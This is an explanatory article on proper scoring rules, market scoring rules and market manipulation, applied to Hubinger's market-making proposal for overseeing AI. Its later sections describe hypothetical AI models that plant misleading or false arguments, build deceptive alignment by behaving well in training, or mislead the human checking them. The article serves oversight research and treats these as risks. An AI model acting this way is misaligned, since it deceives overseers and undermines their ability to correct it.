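# Can market-based oversight of AI resist manipulation by a better-informed trader?

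## How prediction markets and scoring rules pay for information

Market-based oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems that have more information than the people who check their work. They borrow from prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices of the bets serve as forecasts. In *AI safety via market making*, for example, one AI model learns to predict what a human will conclude about a question, and a second model is rewarded for producing text that shifts the prediction. A scheme of this kind can be called a "verdict market". If it works, the human benefits from the second model's information without having to be equally well informed. But can the second model also earn reward by misleading? Statisticians and economists have studied the same question about human forecasters since 1950, and their answers depend on exactly how the payments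 work.

### A price as a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. One example in *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) is a contract that pays $1 if authorities confirm avian flu in the United States before a given date. Suppose a trader is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average winnings and not about how much they vary. If she puts the chance at 30%, she should value the contract at 30 cents, so she will buy it for 20 cents and sell it for 40. Her buying pushes the price up and her selling pushes it down, so the price comes to reflect what the traders know, and observers can read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites a count in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange, forecast US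 presidential elections more accurately than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons.

Treating a price as a probability is still an approximation. Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that when risk-neutral traders disagree, the price gives only a range for the centre of their beliefs. Suppose every trader stakes the same sum and the price is 70 cents. A dollar buys 1.43 contracts but is enough to sell 3.33, because a seller at 70 cents risks only the remaining 30. For purchases to match sales, 70% of the traders must be buyers, and all of them put the chance of the event above 70%, so the median belief is higher than the price. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* argues in reply that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the traders' average belief, and that the gap depends on how much they dislike risk and how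 widely their beliefs vary.

A shortage of traders is a worse problem for anyone who hopes to supervise an AI this way. An ordinary market needs two parties willing to take opposite sides of a bet. Hanson describes a case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware that they know nothing about it. Nobody will bet against the expert, so the expert's information never reaches the price. A single AI that knows much more than everyone around it would create this situation. The supervisor therefore needs a way to buy information from one informed party.

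### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability she stated and what then happened. Some formulas that look sensible reward exaggeration. Suppose the payment is r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it does not, where r is the stated probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects 52 cents if she reports 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and 60 cents if she reports 100%.

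Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the repair to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's quadratic rule subtracts the squared error from a fixed sum. I. J. Good followed in 1952 with the logarithmic rule, under which the payment depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For an event that either happens or does not, the scores are:

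- Quadratic: 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens, and 1 − r² if it does not.
- Logarithmic: ln r if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) if it does not.

A sponsor can multiply either score by a positive number or add a constant without changing the forecaster's incentives.

The quadratic and logarithmic scoring rules are both proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if the forecaster gets her highest expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. If she believes an event has probability q and reports r, her expected quadratic score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². Only the last term depends on her report, so the score is highest when r = q. Her expected logarithmic score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is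 below q, zero at q and negative above it, so this score also peaks at the honest report. Under either rule, raising r increases her score if the event happens and lowers it if it does not, and these effects balance in expectation when r = q.

The rules differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, stating 50% lowers her expected score by 0.09 under the quadratic rule, and stating 99% lowers it by 0.04. Under the logarithmic rule, the same misstatements lower it by 0.19 and 0.43. The logarithmic rule penalizes the 99% forecast more because its score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper rules agree on which forecast is best but can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

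Scoring rules don't require money. Chen and Vaughan (2010) note in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that machine-learning researchers use the same formulas as loss functions, usually with the sign flipped so that lower is better. Minimising the logarithmic loss is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation, the most common way of fitting a model to data. A model trained with this loss to predict a human's verdict is therefore in the same position as Good's forecaster, and it does best by outputting the probability it has learned.

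### Market scoring rules

A scoring rule pays one forecaster for one forecast. With several forecasters, the sponsor gets several numbers with no good way to combine them, and pays repeatedly for information the forecasters share. Hanson's solution was the market scoring rule, in which the market always displays a current probability and anyone may replace it with a new one. Whoever does so receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's, or pays the difference if it is negative.

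The trader cannot change the old score, so she can raise her expected payment only by raising her own expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, that score is highest when she enters the probability she believes. Leaving the probability unchanged pays zero, while moving it to her own belief has a positive expected payment whenever the two differ, so even a lone trader has a reason to take part.

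The version that most later work uses is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. A trader who moves the probability of the outcome that actually occurs from p to p′ receives b·ln(p′/p), where b is a positive number that the sponsor chooses. Say b is 100, the probability of some event stands at 0.5, and a trader moves it to 0.8. If the event happens, she gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0. If it does not, the probability of the actual outcome has gone from 0.5 to 0.2, and she loses 91.6. Someone who believes 0.8 expects to gain 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3. Someone who believes 0.5 and makes the same move expects to lose 22.3. For the trader who believes 0.8, the possible moves from 0.5 compare as follows:

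| New probability | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18.2 | −22.3 | 10.1 |
| 0.7 | 33.6 | −51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | −91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.8 | −160.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.99 | 68.3 | −391.2 | −23.6 |

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) gives the general formula. An honest trader's expected profit is b times the relative entropy between her belief and the market's probability before she trades. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Her expected profit is therefore zero if she agrees with the current forecast and large if her information changes it a great deal.

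Traders using the LMSR type in probabilities and exchange no contracts, but Chen and Vaughan prove that market scoring rules are equivalent to a class of automated market makers, programs that always quote a price for every contract and raise it as people buy. With b = 100, a trader who raises the price from 50 to 80 cents buys 138.6 contracts for $91.60, or about 66 cents each. As before, she gains $47.00 if the event happens, because the contracts pay $138.60, and loses $91.60 if it does not.

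### What the sponsor pays

Because each trader pays off the one before, most of the payments cancel. Suppose three traders in turn move the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.6, then to 0.9, and the event happens. They receive 47.00, −28.77 and 40.55. The total is 58.78, exactly what one trader would have received for moving straight from 0.5 to 0.9. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, writes the sum out in general. Every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves the score of the last report minus the score of the first:

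total paid = [s(r₁) − s(r₀)] + [s(r₂) − s(r₁)] + … + [s(r_T) − s(r_{T−1})] = s(r_T) − s(r₀)

Here r₀ is the sponsor's starting forecast, r_T is the last trader's forecast, and s is the score for the outcome that occurred. The sum telescopes, so the sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many trades occur.

No trader can push a probability above 1, so in an LMSR that starts with N equally likely outcomes, the sponsor never loses more than b·ln N. For two outcomes and b = 100, that is 69.3. The maximum loss is higher if the outcomes do not start equally likely. For example, if the sponsor opens at 0.9 and traders correctly drive the probability towards zero, the loss approaches 230.3. Hanson advises opening at the sponsor's own best estimate, which minimises the expected loss.

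Choosing b is a compromise. Chen and Pennock explain that a few purchases move the price sharply when b is small, while even heavy trading barely moves it when b is large. A larger b also increases the sponsor's maximum loss. In a verdict market the payments are training rewards, so a large b costs the developer no money, but the size of the rewards still matters when the trader has something else to gain.

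Telescoping also limits one simple kind of cheating. A trader who moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.2 and straight back to 0.5 earns zero, whatever the outcome. If the market is her only source of gain and she cannot influence the event, she can profit from a misleading move only if someone else trades before she corrects it.

### What the honesty guarantee assumes

Honest reporting is the best strategy in a market scoring rule only under certain conditions, including that the trader is risk-neutral and has enough money to cover her possible losses. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) studies traders whose limited budgets let them move the price only part of the way to their belief. In the example above, a trader who believes 0.8 but can afford to lose only 50 would stop at about 0.70. With two outcomes, she at least moves the price in the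 right direction. With three or more, Fortnow and Sami prove that no scoring rule meeting mild smoothness conditions always makes a budget-limited trader move the forecast straight towards her belief. Risk aversion and limited budgets are real difficulties for human markets, but they probably matter less in AI training, where standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and the developer sets the stakes.

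Three other assumptions matter much more for an AI trader: that it is myopic, has no outside incentive, and cannot affect the outcome.

A myopic trader maximises the payment for its current move and ignores the effect on later ones. The guarantee covers each move taken by itself. A trader that expects to move again may do better by withholding what it knows, or by bluffing, which Chen and colleagues define as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and then profit from their mistakes. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example of withholding, in which an expert stays silent on Sunday because her forecast, combined with Monday's public news, might reveal the answer she hopes to announce on Tuesday.

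People use the word "myopic" in different ways. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, argues that the framework prevents long-term scheming because it allows for myopic agents "who are blind to past information". But the theory's guarantee breaks when agents plan for later rounds, and an agent with no memory of earlier rounds can still do that.

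An outside incentive is anything the trader gains from the price or the outcome beyond what the market itself pays. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, describes a hypothetical public health agency that uses a prediction market to decide how much flu vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker that trades in this market profits from accurate forecasts, but it may profit more from a forecast of a bad flu season. If so, it has a reason for price manipulation, which is trading to make the price differ from what one believes. In the LMSR example, a company that believes the probability is 0.5 and pushes the price to 0.8 gives up 22.3 in expected profit, so the push is worthwhile if the extra vaccine orders bring in more than that.

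The last assumption is that the trader has no power over the event. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, observe that real markets often violate it, and that the position that gives a trader inside knowledge may also give her influence. A congressional staffer may know better than the public how a key vote will go, and may also be able to change it. Chen and Pennock's example is a software developer who bets on a delivery date and then works faster or slower to win the bet. Outcome manipulation means changing the event, or the record of it, on which the market pays. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, distinguish it from price manipulation. Successful price manipulation leaves a wrong forecast, whereas after successful outcome manipulation the forecast may look perfectly accurate, because the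 trader made it come true. The design of a verdict market exposes it to outcome manipulation, since the event being forecast is a human's conclusion and the trader moves the forecast with arguments that the human may read.

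## The case for training an AI to move a predicted human verdict

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed *AI safety via market making*, a design that uses outcome manipulation. One model forecasts a human's conclusion while another tries to change it. Hubinger hopes the forecaster will learn what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument. He developed the idea from debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In a verdict market, one system does all the arguing and takes whichever side will move the forecast further.

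### The training loop

The scheme involves a market model, M, a trader model, Adv (short for "adversary"), and a human judge, H. In the simplest version the question has a yes-or-no answer, and a training run goes as follows:

1. M reads the question and outputs the probability that H will answer yes.
2. Adv reads the question and writes an argument. It can query M as it does so, for example to find out how M would respond to different texts.
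3. The argument joins the question in a growing transcript, and M reads the transcript and makes a new prediction.
4. Adv and M go on taking turns until M's predictions stop changing or the run reaches a fixed limit.
5. H reads the transcript and states a final probability that the answer is yes.

The developers then adjust each model to reduce its loss. If pₜ is M's prediction at step t and h is H's final probability, the losses for that step are:

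- M: −h ln pₜ − (1 − h) ln(1 − pₜ)
- Adv: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

M's loss is the cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic loss weighted by the probabilities H gives to the two answers, so M minimizes it by predicting H's verdict exactly. Adv's loss is minus the distance M's prediction moves after the argument, so a bigger move in either direction gives Adv a lower loss. For the last argument in a run, the developers can measure the move from M's latest prediction to H's verdict or run M once more.

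After training, the developers deploy M and discard Adv. Nobody has to write arguments or read a transcript, because M has learned to predict where the process would end.

*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes market making as a variant of debate in which the debater tries to change the judge's belief as much as possible. That description is accurate only when M predicts well, because Adv's reward comes from M's forecast, and H's actual belief is used only at the end of the run.

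### A worked run

Suppose the question is whether a software update is safe to install, and M starts at 0.50. Adv first argues that the update passed all 400 tests, and M moves to 0.80. Adv then rebuts its own argument by pointing out that none of the tests covers the code that the update changes, and M drops to 0.35. The run reaches its limit, and H, having read both arguments, also settles on 0.35.

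| Point in the run | M's prediction | Adv's reward for the latest argument | M's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 0.50 | – | 0.69 |
| After the test results | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| After the rebuttal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.65 here, because H remains unsure. M's costly mistake was to follow the first argument.

Adv earned 0.30 for that argument even though it moved M away from the final verdict. Under a market scoring rule, the same move would lose money on average. In the LMSR with b = 100, a trader who pushes the probability of an event from 0.50 to 0.80 when its true probability is 0.35 has an expected loss of 43.1. Adv also keeps the reward for a move it later reverses, so its two moves earn 0.75 in total although they leave M only 0.15 from where it started. Adv therefore faces no penalty for misleading M, and the scheme depends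 on M learning not to be misled.

Training pushes M to learn this because the loss compares every prediction with the verdict at the end of the run, after H has read everything, and never with H's first reaction to an argument. If the rebuttal always follows the argument about test results, M's best prediction on reading that argument is 0.35. An M that can predict the whole exchange gets a lower loss by starting at 0.35 and staying there. Its three losses then total 1.94, compared with 2.46 in the run above, and Adv earns nothing from either argument.

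The more often the rebuttal appears, the more M learns to discount the first argument. Suppose H would end at 0.80 without the rebuttal and 0.35 with it. If the rebuttal appears in four out of five runs, M's best prediction after the first argument is the average verdict, 0.44. If it appears in only one out of five, the best prediction is 0.71, and the misleading argument still works most of the time.

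### Why a stable prediction should be informative

Hubinger uses an imagined market to argue that M can be trusted once its predictions settle. A trader's budget is too small to move the price of contracts on some event, but she can take actions that change the event's probability. With $10 and a price of 50 cents, she can buy 20 contracts. If she then raises the probability to 0.80, the contracts are worth $16 on average, and she makes $6. If she instead bets against the event and lowers its probability to 0.35, her 20 contracts are worth $13 on average, and she makes $3. She earns most from the action that takes the probability furthest from the price.

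At prices other than 50 cents, how far a trader moves the probability is only a rough guide to her profit. If the price is p and the probability after her action is q, each dollar she bets earns (q − p)/p on an increase and (p − q)/(1 − p) on a decrease. At a price of 80 cents, lowering the probability to 0.70 returns 50%, while raising it to 0.95 returns about 19%, even though the second change is larger. Hubinger acknowledges that the two directions have different slopes. Adv's loss simplifies the analogy by treating them alike.

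Suppose that traders like this are active and the price stays at 35 cents. If one of them could move the probability well away from 0.35, she could profit from it, and the price would have to reflect that. A stable price should therefore be close to the probability of the event after all possible manipulation, including manipulation that nobody has carried out yet.

In a verdict market, the event is H's conclusion and the manipulations are arguments. A stable prediction should equal what H would believe after exposure to every possible argument on either side. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for beliefs that hold up under further reflection. He notes in a follow-up, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, that Adv earns no reward once M reaches the equilibrium, because nothing Adv writes moves the prediction. Critics dispute whether training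 would converge to this equilibrium and whether arguments could safely build on M's own answers to simpler questions.

A real run also ends after a limited number of arguments. Hubinger replies that if M's predictions have converged, no further single argument should change them much, because Adv would already have chosen it. But this reply covers only single arguments, and two facts might persuade H together even if neither would alone. A trader that looks only for the best next argument would find that combination only if both facts fit into one argument.

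### Buying truth from a liar

While working on the proposal, Hubinger realised that it resembled an older one by Katja Grace. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace considers a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a plan. The buyer knows an informant who has a lot of evidence, but she doesn't trust him. She can check that each piece of evidence is genuine, but she can't tell what he has left out, so he could probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show her.

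Grace's solution is to pay the informant every time the buyer changes her mind within a set period. Say the buyer starts at "no", and the informant has three documents that would move her to "yes", back to "no", and to "yes" again. If he stops after the second document, he gives up a payment. His most profitable strategy must leave her with the answer that the full evidence supports, because otherwise he could earn one more payment by showing her the rest. She may reach that answer without seeing all the evidence.

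In Hubinger's version, Adv's reward depends on the size of each change in M's probability, while Grace's buyer pays for each switch between two answers. Grace notes that the buyer could learn the truth from the evidence and refuse to admit that she had changed her mind. To make the promise of payment credible, Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to acting or betting on her stated belief. M needs no such commitment because its loss depends only on how well it predicts H, and holding its prediction still to deny Adv a reward would not reduce that loss.

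Grace's buyer has another advantage over H, since Grace assumes that the buyer can verify each piece of evidence. Adv can write anything, including claims that H has no way to check, so the argument that the last belief must be correct doesn't carry over to a verdict market unless something else exposes false claims.

Grace also thinks her method would work for questions about what someone ought to do, even if the informant neither understands nor shares the buyer's values. Being able to handle such questions is a large part of the method's appeal for AI oversight. An ordinary prediction market needs an event to settle the bets, and no event settles a question like whether a plan is wise. A verdict market settles the bets by H's considered judgement instead.

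### Open-ended questions

A model that only answers yes or no is of limited use, especially since, as Hubinger says, it will certainly get some answers wrong and can't explain any of them. He therefore extends the scheme to questions with any answer that H could write down, so M now outputs a probability distribution over possible answers. A language model can already do this, because it generates text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece.

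The loop stays the same. H reads the transcript at the end and writes an answer, and M's loss is high if M gave that answer a low probability. Adv earns more when M's distribution before the argument poorly predicts its distribution afterwards. The deployed M can then write the kind of answer H would give after full consideration, possibly including H's reasons. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, later constructed a mechanism that also generalises market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts.

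Hubinger sees an advantage over debate. Two debaters will defend the two positions they expect to be most convincing. If an engineer choosing a bridge design would, on reflection, prefer a third design that neither debater defends, the debate may never bring it up. Adv can argue for any answer at any step, and it has an incentive to argue for the third design as long as doing so would shift M's prediction. In theory, then, M's final distribution takes account of every position H could find convincing.

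### Cross-examining earlier copies of the trader

To deal with false claims, Hubinger borrows a technique from later versions of debate. The developers attach to each argument a snapshot of Adv from when it wrote that argument. At the next step, Adv can question the snapshot and look for contradictions. It can also examine the snapshot with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a model is doing from its internal computations.

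Suppose the update in the earlier example had failed its tests, and Adv knew this when it claimed otherwise. The claim moves M's prediction from 0.50 to 0.80. At the next step, Adv questions the snapshot, finds an inconsistency and reports it. M then disregards the claim and its prediction returns to 0.50, which earns Adv 0.30 for exposing the lie. A myopic Adv has no reason to keep its earlier lie hidden. If exposure becomes routine, M will learn that such claims don't affect the final verdict and will stop responding to them, so lying will no longer be rewarded.

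*Large Language Model Alignment* says that cross-examination ensures that false arguments are discarded. Hubinger is less certain, saying that it should discourage lies that Adv will later catch, which will "hopefully" be all of them. Cross-examination works only if the later copy can find the deception and explain it in a way that H accepts.

Cross-examination is also aimed at statements that Adv knows to be false. The argument about the 400 tests was misleading but contained no false statements. An informative answer from the snapshot might reveal what the argument left out, but the main protection against a misleading selection of true facts is still the ordinary rebuttal, which earns a reward for moving M.

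### Oversight and myopia

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered Grace's scheme and eventually rejected it. He pointed out that an informant who plans ahead would split information into ever smaller pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger accepts that the same could happen in a verdict market, and he requires both models to be myopic. A myopic Adv should present at once everything that supports its chosen direction.

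He considers this requirement "more of a feature than a bug". Almost every approach to training safe AI needs some form of myopia, he argues, and the form that market making needs should be easier to enforce than the form that debate needs. The difference lies in how far ahead a model may look:

- A model with per-step myopia considers only its loss on the current step, which for Adv means the effect of the argument that it is writing.
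- A model with per-episode myopia can plan across a whole episode, meaning one complete debate or one complete run of the loop, but ignores all other episodes.

Debaters have to plan several exchanges ahead to win, so debate can require at most per-episode myopia, meaning that a debater cares only about the current debate. A debater without this myopia might try to do well across many debates. It could then behave well during training so that developers deploy it, and pursue other goals afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

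Hubinger argues that an overseer enforcing per-step myopia only has to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all. Enforcing per-episode myopia requires the overseer to establish that a model which does plan ahead always stops planning at the end of the episode. It should be considerably easier to detect whether a model plans ahead than how far ahead it plans.

This judgement is plausible, but Hubinger offers no test of it, and language models complicate it. Each step in a verdict market is a whole argument that may run to hundreds of words, and Adv has to plan how the early sentences will support the later ones to write a good one. An overseer who finds signs of planning inside Adv would still have to work out whether that planning extends beyond the current argument.

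Hubinger's definition of myopia also requires more than a short planning horizon. He explains in the comments on his post that Adv must treat M's current prediction as given and consider only what its argument will cause. Suppose Adv sometimes withheld information at random, so that M's early predictions stayed poor and each argument moved them further. Adv could then earn more at every step without planning for later ones, but Hubinger would still class it as non-myopic. He says that rewarding Adv one step at a time avoids giving it an incentive against the right kind of myopia but doesn't guarantee that Adv will acquire it.

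For a stronger guarantee, Hubinger adds an oversight term to each model's loss. H, who can consult M, examines the model for signs that it is optimising for more than the current step, and the model's loss goes up if H finds them. He hopes these checks will become more accurate as M gets better at predicting H's considered judgement, provided that M's training includes many questions about oversight.

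For Adv, this provides a separate overseer. Hubinger considers that better than having debaters police each other, although he notes that developers could add an overseer to debate too. M's case is harder because cross-examination does nothing to prevent M from becoming deceptive, and M is the model that people will use. M would also be helping H examine M, so a deceptive M could mislead H.

Training M purely to predict does not make it myopic, as Hubinger notes, because a prediction can influence the event it describes. Adv responds to M's predictions, so M could in principle choose predictions that make the verdict easier to predict. The oversight has to ensure that M predicts as if its answer had no influence on the verdict.

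### What Hubinger concedes

Hubinger presents the proposal as untested and calls for experiments. He thinks developers could produce both models by fine-tuning language models, but says it is unclear how effective the training would be. He also describes the practical value of his proposed safeguards for myopia as "still pretty unknown". *From Competition to Coordination* later tried the loop by prompting existing language models. The scheme requires developers to make two models safe, whereas debate involves only one, since a single model can play both debaters.

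The resulting system would answer questions, and Hubinger accepts that its usefulness depends on how valuable people find predictions of their own considered opinions. He thinks such a system would be enough if advanced AI is used mainly for intellectual work, such as advising chief executives or AI researchers. It would be much less suitable for tasks like controlling a robot's fine movements.

Hubinger's most serious concession is that market making, like debate, may have what he calls deceptive equilibria, in which false arguments convince H more than true ones do. He hopes that cross-examination will make this less likely, but the losses do not prevent it. If H would reject a sound rebuttal in the software example and end at 0.80, then predicting 0.80 minimises M's loss, whether or not the update is safe.

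## The case that manipulators lose money and leave prices accurate

Adv earns a reward for any argument that moves M, honest or not, so protection against a misleading Adv has to come from how everyone else responds to it. Some economists believe this response is enough in human markets. Robin Hanson, who devised the market scoring rule, and Ryan Oprea argue that a trader who tries to distort a price loses money, fails to shift the price on average, and may even leave it more accurate. They later became more cautious about the gain in accuracy. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004) claims it without qualification, while *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) says only that it can happen.

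### How prices form in the Kyle model

The argument builds on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Take a contract that pays one cent for every percentage point of the vote that a candidate wins. On public information it is worth 50 cents, with a standard deviation of 10 cents. An informed trader knows what the contract will pay and trades for profit. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as insuring against a loss or making a mistake. A market maker takes the other side of every order. He sees only the total, y, and competition forces him to set the price at the contract's expected value given that total:

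p = v₀ + λy

Here v₀ is 50 cents, and λ is the number of cents the price rises for each contract that traders buy.

Heavy buying could mean that the informed trader has good news or that the noise traders happen to be buying. The more noise there is, the less the market maker can learn from an order, and the smaller λ becomes. With a smaller λ, the informed trader's buying raises the price less, so she places larger orders. With one informed trader, these larger orders exactly offset the added noise. The price resolves half of the variance in the contract's value however much noise there is, which cuts the typical error (its standard deviation) from 10 cents to 7.1. Her profit still grows in proportion to the noise, because it comes from the noise traders' losses.

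The model seems to fit real prediction markets reasonably well. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) used a method derived from the model to identify traders whose trades added significant information to the price. The remaining traders affected prices much as noise traders would.

### A trader with a target price

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target, T. Her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the price and T, so missing by two cents is four times as bad as missing by one. The other participants don't know T, but they know its average, T̄, and the strength of her preference, w. She has no information about the vote.

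A simplified version of the model shows why her average target has no effect. Let m be the number of contracts she buys and m̄ the number that others expect her to buy. The market maker subtracts the expected purchase before he draws any conclusion from the total:

p = v₀ + λ(x + u + m − m̄)

Here x is the informed trader's order and u is the noise traders' order. Buying more than expected raises the price the manipulator pays, so her expected trading profit is −λm(m − m̄). She chooses m to maximise that profit minus w(p − T)², and setting the slope of her expected payoff to zero gives:

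2m − m̄ + 2λw(m − m̄) = 2w(T − v₀)

Averaging both sides over her possible targets gives m̄ = 2w(T̄ − v₀). Substituting this back in leaves:

m − m̄ = w(T − T̄) / (1 + λw)

The price depends on m − m̄, the difference between her target and the target others expected. Suppose w is 10 and the average target is 70 cents. Everyone expects her to buy 400 contracts, so she has to buy 400 just to keep the price at 50 cents. If she bought none, the market maker would take the shortfall for bad news and lower the price.

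The surprise in her target, T − T̄, does move the price. But it averages zero and is unrelated to the vote, so for everyone else it acts as extra noise. Hanson concludes in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006) that a manipulator is just another kind of noise trader.

### Why more noise can make prices more accurate

Extra noise would make the price less accurate if nobody changed their behaviour, but Hanson expects informed traders to respond in two ways. They trade more on the information they already have, which in Kyle's model is enough to restore the original accuracy. They also put more effort into finding new information, because there is more money to win from noise traders, and this can make the price more accurate than it was before the extra noise.

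Suppose anyone can learn the vote share through research that costs $2.50. If n traders do so, each earns σS/(√n(n + 1)) before research costs, where σ is the 10-cent standard deviation of the contract's value and S is the standard deviation of all noise orders combined. The variance of the price error is σ²/(n + 1). With only ordinary noise traders, S is 100 contracts. A manipulator with a w of 10 and a target that varies by about 21 cents raises S to 200.

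| Informed traders | Typical price error | Profit each, no manipulator | Profit each, with manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 cents | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | 5.8 cents | $2.36 | $4.71 |
| 3 | 5.0 cents | $1.44 | $2.89 |
| 4 | 4.5 cents | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Without the manipulator, only one trader does the research, because a second would earn less than the research costs. With her, three traders find the research worthwhile, and the typical error in the price falls from 7.1 cents to 5.0. She loses $6.50 on average and the ordinary noise traders lose $2.17, which together fund the $8.66 that the three researchers earn.

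The improvement comes entirely from the new researchers. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models a market in which nobody can respond this way. The manipulator holds a contract that pays according to an asset's price, then trades the asset to move that price. Every order is for one unit and informed traders arrive with a fixed probability, so informed trading cannot increase. Dai, Jia and Yu prove that the manipulator always makes the asset's price less informative in this setting. She sometimes takes the place of an informed trader, and her uninformed purchases make everyone else's purchases weaker evidence of the asset's value. This result is compatible with Hanson and Oprea's, because informed trading can expand in their model.

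### What the argument requires

The argument requires the other traders to know that manipulation is possible and have a fair idea of its average direction. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007) gives the example of insiders who want a market to overestimate their stadium's profits. If their desire is unusually strong, they may succeed. But traders will then overcorrect for some other stadium whose insiders care less than usual, so the errors balance out across stadiums. The price for a single stadium can still mislead anyone who has to decide about it.

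Some traders must also be able to find information independently of the manipulator, and they need enough money to bet against her. Hanson argues that even Bill Gates, then the richest person alive, had little money compared with all speculators combined. Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) objects that Hanson's theory unrealistically ignores traders' dislike of risk. Hanson answers in the 2006 chapter that risk matters little when the bets are small relative to what the traders as a group can bear. This seems reasonable for a small market, although Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found in the laboratory that well-funded, single-minded manipulators could make a price useless.

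Hanson and Oprea are open about their many assumptions, which include that budgets are unlimited, trading costs nothing, there is only one manipulator, and everyone knows how strongly that manipulator wants to move the price. A critic quoted the list in the comments on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson defended the theory, and wanted them to analyse average and worst cases instead.

Even when all this holds, a market with a smaller average error can do more harm. Hanson imagines a market that estimates the chance of a terrorist attack. If terrorists push the price down before their largest attacks, the market could become more accurate on average while underestimating the chance of the most harmful attacks.

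The last condition is that the manipulator's trades carry no information about the outcome. The derivation above depends on this, because the market maker can safely discount her orders only if he can learn nothing about the vote from them.

### Telling an insider from a manipulator

Readers challenged this condition in the comments on Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*. One asked how a market distinguishes a trader who knows something from one who wants others to think she does, and the reply was "Ex post, it doesn't; ex ante, it does." In other words, nobody can tell which kind of trader made a particular trade, but the price is still right on average over all the traders who might have made it.

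The objector replied with an example. Suppose a quick look at a question suggests a probability of 60%, and careful research raises it to 65%. One insider has data that nobody else can find, which puts it at 64%. The objector asked how the insider could move the price to 64% if other traders would stop a manipulator from moving it to 66%.

An insider can usually move the price part of the way to the true probability, but a manipulator can move it too. Suppose the price is 50% and a stranger starts buying. Half of such buyers are insiders who know the true probability is 90%. The other half are manipulators who know nothing, so 50% is still the best estimate when one of them buys. Because other traders can't tell which kind of buyer she is, the rational price after the purchase is 70%, the average of the two. That price is correct on average, but it is 20 points too low when the buyer is an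 insider and 20 points too high when she is a manipulator.

Ignoring the buyer would be worse, since the price would then be 40 points too low half the time, and the average squared error would double. *Manipulation of Prediction Markets*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, compares this to reading an opponent's mannerisms in poker. Some are fake, but a player does better by watching them than by ignoring them. According to the post, a hidden manipulator will therefore succeed at least partly. The simulations in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) likewise predict that later trades undo only part of a manipulation when traders learn from the price.

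An honest insider might prove herself by continuing to buy, because at 70% she still expects to profit on each contract, while a manipulator expects to lose. This works only if the manipulator's outside gain is too small to cover those losses. Chen, Gao and colleagues show that traders can't establish trust when an outside incentive would be large enough to cover the losses and they are unsure whether it exists. A losing trade doesn't rule out inside knowledge. In *Microstructure Bluffing with Nested Information*, Chakraborty and Yılmaz (2007) find that an insider may have a reason to bluff early on.

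*Manipulation of Prediction Markets* recommends identifying traders so that accurate ones can build a reputation, or restricting the market to a small trusted group if manipulation remains a serious worry.

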